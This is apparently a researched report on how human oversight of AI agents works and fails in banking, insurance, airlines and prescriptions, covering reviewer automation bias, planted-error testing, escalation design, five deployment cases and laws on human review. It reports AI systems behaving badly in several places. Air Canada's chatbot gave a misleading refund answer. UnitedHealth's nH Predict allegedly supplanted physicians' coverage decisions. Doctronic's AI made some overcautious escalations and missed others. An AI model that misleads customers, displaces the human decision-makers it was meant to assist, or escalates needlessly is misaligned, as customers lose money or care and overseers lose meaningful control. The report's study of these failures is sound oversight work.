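Green argues that such policies can then do more harm than having none. They legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. They also let the agency and its supplier shift responsibility to that person. A bank might do the same by launching an agent that wrongly refuses one dispute in ten and assuring its board that staff will catch the mistakes. If staff catch 45% of them, more than one in twenty disputes is still wrongly refused, with a reviewer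 recorded as having approved the refusal.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

There are reasons to doubt the most pessimistic reading. The pathologists kept to their own view in most cases, and the very experienced radiologists caught nearly half of the wrong suggestions. A person can also hear an objection that the system never considered. Green's main demand still applies, though, because a bank that relies on its reviewers to make the agent safe can plant errors and measure how many they catch. Public approval is harder to apply to a private firm, but a supervisor could ask for the evidence instead.

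### Why supervisors have doubts

Financial supervisors have reached some of the same conclusions by considering speed and volume. Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed agents that trade and pay on people's behalf in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave on 30 June. She said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions, and suggested that firms may need more sophisticated governance and accountability. Seers (2026), who covered the speech for Reuters, saw a potential shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were sufficient.

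The invented bank's numbers support her view. If each of the 10,000 daily contacts involves five actions and a person takes one minute to approve each action, approvals take 833 hours a day. The bank would need about 150 reviewers, who would spend most of their time approving harmless lookups.

Firms have raised the same problem with the Bank of England. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants saw traditional controls under strain. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month give more detail. The consortium's members come from banks, technology firms and universities, and speak for themselves, not the Bank. One member expected errors to become hard to detect as firms adopt more AI, and thought firms might have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real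 time rather than its outputs. Others thought agents may act too quickly for ordinary escalation. Some also worried that a kill switch could block payments as well as stop the faulty system.

The Bank of England reports that consortium members at the June meeting observed that firms widely rely on a human in the loop, but that this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and sees how its systems respond. But one of the consortium's case studies used human review as a safeguard, together with adversarial testing and records that an auditor can check.

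The officials in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* prefer that firms take responsibility for the whole process, as they did before they used generative AI. (Another version of the article names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the Financial Stability Board.) At the bank, the head of card disputes would be responsible for all 10,000 contacts, including the 9,200 that no reviewer sees. Unlike a reviewer, that person can change the threshold, hire staff or switch off the agent.

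The Financial Stability Board strengthened its advice on AI agents between the June draft and the final version in October, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The final version asks for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The Board also dropped a recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that they don't reason like humans. DIGIT notes that the practices are voluntary.

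Breeden and the Board can both be right, because a person can't approve every lookup but can approve a wire transfer. An executive responsible for the whole process answers for the average error rate and won't notice one wrong refusal, so someone still needs to look at the case of the cardholder with the disputed $180.

### Fewer and harder cases

One remedy is to show reviewers fewer cases, with a larger share of mistakes among them. This may help because people who rarely find anything seem to stop looking properly. In a visual search study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

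An escalation threshold concentrates mistakes in this way. If the agent would get 2% of all contacts wrong but 20% of the escalated ones, a reviewer who handles 41 escalated cases a day would see about eight mistakes, compared with fewer than one in 41 random contacts. This is a reason to send people 800 cases instead of 10,000, even if staff cost nothing.

The remedy has two drawbacks. A day without easy cases is tiring, and reviewers who see only escalated cases can't find missed escalations. In the food-benefit simulation, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached the target when people checked only what the AI had flagged, depending on how well the people did. When ordinary review of other cases also continued, 24 to 27 reached it. The daily sample of 50 closed contacts would give the bank a small version of that ordinary review.

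### Planted errors

The bank can also put known mistakes into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The Financial Stability Board's draft advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. A high approval rate may mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is right, and the bank can use the planted mistakes to find out which.

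They may also keep people alert. In later experiments on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to reduce misses, and most failed. A short retraining period with many targets and full feedback did work, and people missed fewer targets for a while even when targets were rare again. The researchers explain the original effect as a change in how readily people report a target, not in how well they see it. Reviewers who get this training may therefore also raise more false alarms, and the bank has to staff for them.

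The timing of the feedback could also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A reviewer who sees several of the agent's convincing mistakes in the first week may be less likely to become complacent than one who sees fifty correct suggestions in a row. Neither source tested this on bank staff.

If planted cases make up 1% of the queue, the team reviews eight a day, which takes only about an hour in total. Over 20 working days, it sees 160. If it catches 120, the bank can be fairly confident that the team's true catch rate is between 68% and 81%. But each reviewer sees only about eight, and one who catches six could have a true rate anywhere from 41% to 93%. A month of planted errors is therefore enough to judge the review system, but too little to rank reviewers fairly. The bank also has to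 make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real customer.

### Second reviewers

The bank can require two people to agree on the most serious decisions. The Financial Stability Board's draft mentions dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value, but gives no figures for how many errors this prevents.

If the two reviewers make mistakes independently and each catches 45.5% of the agent's errors, as the very experienced radiologists did, the chance that both miss an error is 0.545 × 0.545, or 30%, so together they would catch 70%. But two people who read the same false summary are not independent. If the agent left out the June cancellation, both may refuse the claim for the same reason, and the second signature would only make the mistake look more certain. The second reviewer should therefore start from the transcript, without seeing the agent's suggestion or the first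 reviewer's decision.

A second review of all 800 cases would double the team to 40. If the bank limits it to the 80 refusals that could do the most harm, two more reviewers are enough. Using another AI model would be even cheaper, but AI systems can also defer to false information. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports a pilot test in which an imaging agent received a false finding and then had to defend or revise its own reading. How far the agent deferred depended on the finding's supposed source. The bank would need to test an AI second reviewer with planted errors too.

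## What has happened in real deployments?

Outsiders can't test a real firm's escalation path by planting errors in its queue, so they usually have to judge how it performed from a court ruling, a press statement or a union notice. Five cases are documented well enough to follow, involving an airline, a bank, a payments company, a health insurer and a prescription service. The prescription service is the best available example of a handoff that worked.

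### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a wrong answer from an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page explaining that the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel.

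The chatbot answered the question itself, but Moffatt also phoned the airline the same day to ask how large the discount would be. The representative quoted a fare of about $380 each way. The tribunal saw no evidence that the representative mentioned whether a customer could apply for the discount afterwards. A representative who could see the chat might have corrected the mistake before Moffatt bought the return ticket five days later.

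Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for the two flights and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. On 5 February, Moffatt was still emailing the airline and sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

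Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline is responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The airline had brought very little evidence. It relied on its contract terms without producing them, and it offered no figure for the bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted the one Moffatt had heard on the phone.

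Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so readers can't tell from the ruling whether it was a language model or a simple script, or whether it could transfer a customer to staff. They also can't tell how many other travellers got the same answer.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot worked out what each caller wanted and escalated calls to a specialist where appropriate. The bank therefore needed enough specialists to take the escalated calls.

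In July, the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a notice to members, reports that the bank said the bot had reduced call volumes. But staff told the union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

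The bank reversed its decision in August. It told Information Age that its assessment of the roles "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologised to the staff, who could keep their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy. According to the union, management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The 45 roles were less than 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact centre staff, but even a small cut matters when a team is already close to full capacity.

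The bank has since put more money into human support. In June 2026, it committed a further A$140 million to customer service for the coming financial year, in an announcement that mostly describes branch upgrades (CommBank, 2026). It also promised that customers could start a task online and continue by phone or in a branch without repeating themselves, which would be a warm transfer. In an article on its use of AI, the bank says it tells callers when they are dealing with AI and offers them other channels. It says call centre waiting times have fallen by "up to 40%", which could mean much smaller reductions at most times of day.

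None of these accounts gives call volumes or waiting times for the winter of 2025, or shows that the bot sent callers to the wrong specialist. The bot may have reduced simple calls while other calls increased for unrelated reasons. The documented mistake is the bank's forecast of how many staff it would need, which it corrected before those 45 people stopped serving customers.

### Klarna's return to human agents

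Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 human agents. A year later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

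An outside test suggests that customers could already reach a human. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried the bot in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents, made nothing up and quickly passed him to human support. He was unimpressed and called it basically a filter. For a regulated firm, though, a limited bot that hands over quickly may be a better choice than one that invents a refund policy.

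The change was also smaller than the headlines implied. Siemiatkowski said Klarna's pilot had two new freelance agents, who could choose their own hours. The company's policy was still not to replace employees who left, and a spokesperson described it as "very much still AI-first". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was still using a few thousand outsourced human agents and hoped the new arrangement would eventually replace them.

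Siemiatkowski didn't define "lower quality", and the reports contain no error rates, waiting times or figures for customers who failed to reach a person. Orosz's test doesn't show what happened to a customer with a complicated payment dispute. The case is good evidence that a chief executive regretted a cost-cutting strategy, but it provides very little evidence about Klarna's handoffs.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

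Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. After a hospital stay, a member may need several weeks in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides how much of that it will cover. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage for this care.

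UnitedHealth disputes this. A spokesperson for its Optum division said that the tool isn't used to make coverage determinations and described it as a guide to the help a patient may need. Coverage decisions, the spokesperson said, follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, but the plaintiffs allege that the program took over that role. A physician who signs whatever a program recommends would appear in a diagram of the process as a named reviewer but would not provide a useful review.

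The judge dismissed several claims under state law but let the contract claims continue. The March order in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) then settled what evidence UnitedHealth has to produce. The list includes:

- how it trained staff and whether its procedures changed when it adopted nH Predict
- whether it designed the program to supplant physicians' decisions
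- the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations
- what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the program

UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the program's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs get a lot of evidence about the people around the program and little about how it calculates its predictions. The claims rest on a promise that people would decide, which UnitedHealth could have broken even with a perfectly accurate program. The case therefore doesn't show that courts generally care more about human oversight than accuracy.

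The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't by itself show that the extra denials were wrong or that the physicians had stopped making the decisions.

The two sides were still arguing over damages in August. In their filing in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), the plaintiffs said one measure would be how much members overpaid for their insurance. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Until then, the public record can't establish how often physicians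 disagreed with nH Predict, how long they spent on each case or what happened to those who disagreed often. Practice may also have varied, since UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees helped issue the notices that end coverage.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, the health technology company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, which can suspend some rules for companies that test AI under supervision. The conditions are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of 192. It can't renew controlled substances or change a treatment.

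The system first confirms the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the prescription label or pill bottle. It then checks the details against Surescripts, a prescription database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.

A case can reach a physician in three ways. The patient can ask for one at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The system must also escalate if it detects conflicting information, signs of a complication from the drug, or a case too complex for its safety thresholds. For example, it must escalate if Surescripts lists a newer prescription with a different dose.

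Human review then decreases in three phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate.

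| The AI's choice | The physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

Of all the figures from these deployments, the six requests in the second row come closest to a measured rate of missed escalations. They were discovered because physicians also reviewed the cases that the AI would have closed alone. In this phase, a physician could ask for a laboratory result before the patient got the drug, so the safeguard worked even when the AI failed to escalate. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor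 to moderate at worst.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that these numbers come from a small sample and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has started an independent review. If the results covered 250 requests, physicians would have wanted more information on about 16 of 180 recommended renewals, and the true rate could be from 6% to 14%. The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could miss any symptom it had not asked about.

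The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The State of Utah answers in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a reasonable benchmark for judgement calls, but it is less reassuring about rare, serious mistakes, which a small sample may not contain.

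The later phases will depend much more on the AI's own escalations. If physicians would still want more information on 9% of its renewals, that would be 90 of every 1,000 renewals in the third phase. The monthly sample would include five to nine of those 90, after the patients had received their drugs.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had not consulted it and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was reviewing every refill decision, but that reason no longer applies once the first phase ends. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that physicians were still reviewing every refill but that the company expected to automate the process fully soon. The state has meanwhile removed one drug from the list and tightened the requirements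 on health records and continuity of care.

Even this careful design has gaps. If the AI can't confirm a patient's identity or read the label, it apologises and gives an email address for technical support, which isn't a handoff by the standard in *SCOPE*. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the physician who first prescribed the drug and leaves it to the patient to mention the renewal, although the renewal appears in Surescripts. The agreement also protects clinicians from some licensing penalties when their only role is to be the named prescriber on an AI renewal, so their name on a prescription isn't evidence that they reviewed it.

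Utah is expanding its programme anyway. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state has added three pilots, including one for first prescriptions for acne. These patients have no earlier prescription for the AI to check against, so the programme has to rely more on its escalation rules.

### Five ways a handoff can fail

The failures in these cases fall into five types, some with much better evidence than others.

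| Type of failure | Closest example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No way to a person | Doctronic's email address for patients who fail the identity check | Written into the agreement, but with no count of patients affected |
| A way that was too slow | 83 days from Moffatt's application to Air Canada's admission | Emails before the tribunal |
| A person without context | The Air Canada representative who quoted the fare | Likely, since nothing shows that the representative knew about the chat |
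| A person without authority | UnitedHealth's physicians, if they could not depart from nH Predict | An allegation at most, and UnitedHealth denies that the tool made the decisions |
| An error that never triggered escalation | The chatbot's answer about bereavement fares | The tribunal's finding that the answer was misleading |

Commonwealth Bank's planned job cuts might have produced the second type if the bank had gone ahead with them. Klarna's case doesn't fit any of the five types, because nobody has described a particular customer whose handoff failed.

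Three of the five failures occurred in the Air Canada case, one after another. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, the phone representative didn't correct it, and the email exchange took months. Better handling at either of the later stages would have repaired much of the damage, even if the chatbot had been no better. By February, the airline had the screenshot and the death certificate, so it wasn't refusing for lack of context. The representative may have had no authority to pay, or the airline may have decided not to. The ruling doesn't establish which, and each would need a different remedy.

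### What case reports leave out

Moffatt's case is public because Moffatt kept a screenshot, wrote emails for months and then went to a tribunal over less than $900. Most people in that position would probably have given up. People rarely file claims or write articles when a chatbot quickly passes a customer to the right person.

The number of public failures is therefore a poor measure of how often handoffs fail. If the invented bank misses 92 escalations a day, it misses about 33,600 a year. Suppose one in 10,000 of these leads to a published ruling. The bank would appear in about three rulings a year, while a bank with a tenth as many misses would appear in about one every three years. In any single year, an outsider could easily see no difference between them. Consumer complaints about bank chatbots give a larger sample, but they also leave out customers who didn't complain.

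Public reports of success often come from the firms themselves, as with Klarna's claim that its AI did the work of 700 agents and Commonwealth Bank's claim of shorter waits. Utah is an exception because the state made monthly reports a condition of the pilot. The reports must include how often the AI accepted and refused requests and how often physicians agreed.

Details also change as people retell a case. Ivanova writes that Air Canada had to give back $880, but that is what Moffatt claimed, not what the tribunal awarded. Information Age lists Klarna among companies that rehired staff after replacing them with AI, but Klarna had described two freelancers in a pilot and thousands of outsourced agents who had never left.

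None of the five cases includes a fair comparison with the same work done entirely by people. Airline staff sometimes misstate refund policies too, and physicians renew prescriptions without asking about side effects. To find out whether the AI made things better or worse, a firm would need to send similar requests to the AI and to staff working without it, then check the results in the same way.

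## When does the law require a human?

Air Canada lost the Moffatt case because the answer on its website was misleading. An employee who gave the same answer could have made the airline liable too, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a person should have answered Moffatt.

Other laws do require a person, but they create different rights and duties. Some require a firm to supervise an AI system while it runs. Others let a customer demand a review of a decision, reserve the decision for a professional, or give the customer a right to reach a human agent. A firm can comply with one kind and break another. For example, a bank may answer the phone in seconds but offer a refused loan applicant nobody who can change the decision.

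### Oversight while the system runs

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the company that develops the system (the provider), and Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Both articles apply to a bank that builds and uses its own system.

Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

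- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 requires separate confirmation by two people only when a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the article is generally meant to address risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and record keeping.

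According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must appoint human overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. A bank that follows the governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets the monitoring duty, but it must still appoint competent overseers.

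Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload, or a share of errors that overseers must catch. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were competent, trained and free to disagree with the AI, but they still got fewer than half the cases right when its suggestion was wrong. A hospital could appoint people like them and comply with the wording of Article 26.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the awareness requirement, criticises the Act for focusing on providers, because the design of the work and its context also cause automation bias. At the bank, the provider could put a warning about over-reliance on every screen, but the bank sets the time targets and the length of the override form.

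Technical standards were supposed to fill in some of the detail. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

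That delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 moves the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but as of December 2026 neither article binds any bank, insurer or hospital.

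Systems already in use on the start date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that installs a credit-scoring model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption may be less useful for AI agents, which firms upgrade often, but that depends largely on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

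For AI systems of every kind, firms already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendments specify that firms don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### A right to have a decision reviewed

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The amendments to the AI Act don't affect the GDPR, so Article 22 still applies during the delay.

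Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A firm therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made avoidance harder still in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. By the same reasoning, an agent's suggestion might count as the decision if the bank's reviewers almost always follow it. That isn't settled, because SCHUFA passed its scores to other companies, while the bank's agent and reviewers are within the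 same company.

One law and one proposal also affect this right. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, lets loan applicants ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. The European Commission's proposal, from November 2025, would instead favour firms by clarifying that they can rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

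The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Firms may now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define "meaningful", but firms must consider how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts.

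California's rules on automated decision-making technology take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply when technology substantially replaces a human in a significant decision about someone's finances, housing, education, work or healthcare. With some exceptions, the business must then let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules don't apply if a qualified reviewer takes part in every decision. This gives firms a strong incentive to add a reviewer, but they don't have to show that the reviewer catches any mistakes.

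The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced a broader AI law that never took effect, starts on the same day. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about lending, insurance, healthcare and several other matters, even if a person makes the final choice. A consumer who gets an adverse outcome can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a lawsuit by xAI could still delay the law.

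The four regimes differ in what they expect of the reviewer:

| Rule | Power over the decision | Knowledge | What the reviewer must examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Can change it | Competent to change it | All relevant data |
| UK Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California | Can make or change it | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information |
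| Colorado | Can approve, modify or override it | Trained, and informed about the tool's limits and main factors | Relevant primary evidence that is available |

Colorado also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". This comes closer than the other rules to setting a standard for the quality of the review, and a firm could test whether its reviewers meet it by planting errors in the output. None of the rules requires a firm to measure how often its reviewers are right.

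The right in Colorado is heavily qualified, because firms only have to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define. An insurer might argue that reviewing a $40 claim costs more than the claim is worth, and the simplest form of the cost rule would give that argument some support. The attorney general enforces the law and must adopt rules to clarify it by 1 January.

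Businesses and consumer groups are still arguing over those rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to a presumption in the October draft. Officials would presume that the technology materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the outcome was consistent with it. The firm could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption penalises accurate technology, because a reviewer can reach the same answer independently.

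Agreement alone is weak evidence that the reviewer copied the agent. Suppose the bank's agent decides 95% of disputes correctly, and a reviewer who never sees its answer decides 97% correctly. If their mistakes are independent and the only choices are to credit or refuse, they will agree on about 92% of cases. But reviewers do sometimes copy, and the firm is in a much better position than the customer to show that they didn't.

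Crenshaw is less convincing on what the review requires. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained person with the authority to override the output, and objects that the draft rules go further. But the statute's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the output, and have enough information to understand it. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other organisations in asking for stronger rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking groups were among those worried about the timetable.

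### Decisions reserved for a professional

Health insurance has some of the firmest rules, because they apply before the patient receives a refusal. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The insurer must also periodically review how its AI performs and let state regulators inspect the system.

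The bill doesn't stop an insurer from using AI to approve care, so it works like the hard limit on denials described earlier. The insurer can't avoid this restriction by showing that its AI is more accurate than its physicians.

A similar federal rule applies to Medicare Advantage plans. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable health professional must review the case. Since January 2024, the reviewer has needed expertise appropriate to the requested service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, told plans in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions. But they must consider the patient's actual condition, not just a predicted length of stay, before ending coverage of nursing-facility care. In 2025 the agency left proposed additional AI safeguards out of its final rule for 2026.

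The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege something close to what the agency's guidance forbids, though UnitedHealth disputes it.

These rules specify who decides and what that person must consider, but set no minimum time for the review. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a software system to help deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting and described the system as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures. A physician can hardly consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short would break the California rule if the denial was based on medical necessity. It would be much less clear whether a ninety-second review broke the rule, and a regulator would need the insurer's records to find out what the physician had opened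 and read.

### A right to reach a person

A customer may need a human before anyone has made a decision. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes customers caught in "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers because the problem is beyond its abilities, and offers no way to reach a person. One customer with a credit card payment due that day was stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee.

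Another complaint closely matches the running example. A customer disputed a transaction through a bank's chat service, where an agent promised to open a dispute and give a conditional credit within 48 hours. The credit hadn't arrived by the next week, and a second agent confirmed that the first had never opened a dispute. The second agent made the same promise and didn't keep it either. The complaint doesn't make clear whether these agents were software or people, so it is better evidence of a broken dispute process than of a bad chatbot. The Bureau gives no rate for such failures. It estimated that 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and even a very reliable service would produce some complaints at that scale.

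The report did not give customers a right to reach a human. According to a footnote, it isn't meant to impose obligations or interpret any law. A bank can still be liable if its chatbot breaks an existing law. In August 2024 the Biden administration announced that the Bureau would start work on a rule to let customers reach a human by pressing a single button, but no rule followed. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including an opinion that large banks could break the law by making customers who want account information deal with a chatbot that doesn't understand them.

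The banking industry responds that customers should judge service levels for themselves. If a bank's chatbot makes it hard to reach staff, they can move to another bank. The Bureau had already given two reasons to doubt this. People usually discover poor service only when something goes wrong, after they have signed up, and nobody chooses their mortgage servicer or credit reporting company. The industry's argument is stronger for current accounts, where customers have a choice, than for mortgages, but even a current account customer can't resolve a disputed payment by changing banks.

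Some European lawmakers have decided to require access to a person rather than leave it to competition. Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, transport and telecoms. These firms can't make an automated system the only way for customers to get help, and a customer who phones can ask for a person. The law also sets a target of answering 95% of these calls within three minutes. Firms have until late December 2026 to adapt. Spain has separate complaint rules for financial firms, so a bank would have to work out how the two sets of rules apply together.

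The target is demanding. In the earlier staffing example, 20 reviewers who were busy 85% of the time kept the average wait to one minute, but about 13% of callers would still wait longer than three minutes. The bank would need 22 reviewers to get that below 5%. A supervisor can easily check the waiting time, but a bank could meet the target with staff who answer immediately and can't authorize refunds.

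Since June 2026, EU law on financial services sold at a distance has given a similar right to consumers who deal with a firm through online tools such as chatbots. They can ask for a person before they sign a contract, but afterwards only "in justified cases". EU negotiators also agreed in November 2025 on a payments regulation that would require payment firms to offer human customer support as well as chatbots.

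### Which rules would cover the disputed $180?

If the invented bank served customers in all of these places and its AI agent refused the cardholder's claim on its own, her right to have a person involved would depend mostly on where she lived.

| Rule | Would it give her a person? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No. Payment disputes aren't on the Annex III list, and the high-risk rules haven't started |
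| GDPR Article 22 | Only if losing $180 affects her significantly |
| UK Act | Only if losing $180 affects her significantly |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Probably not, because the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law |
| Colorado's law | Unclear. Financial services are covered, but low-stakes decisions and fraud prevention aren't |
| Health insurance rules | No |
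| Spain's customer service law | Yes if she phones, provided that this part of the law applies to the bank |
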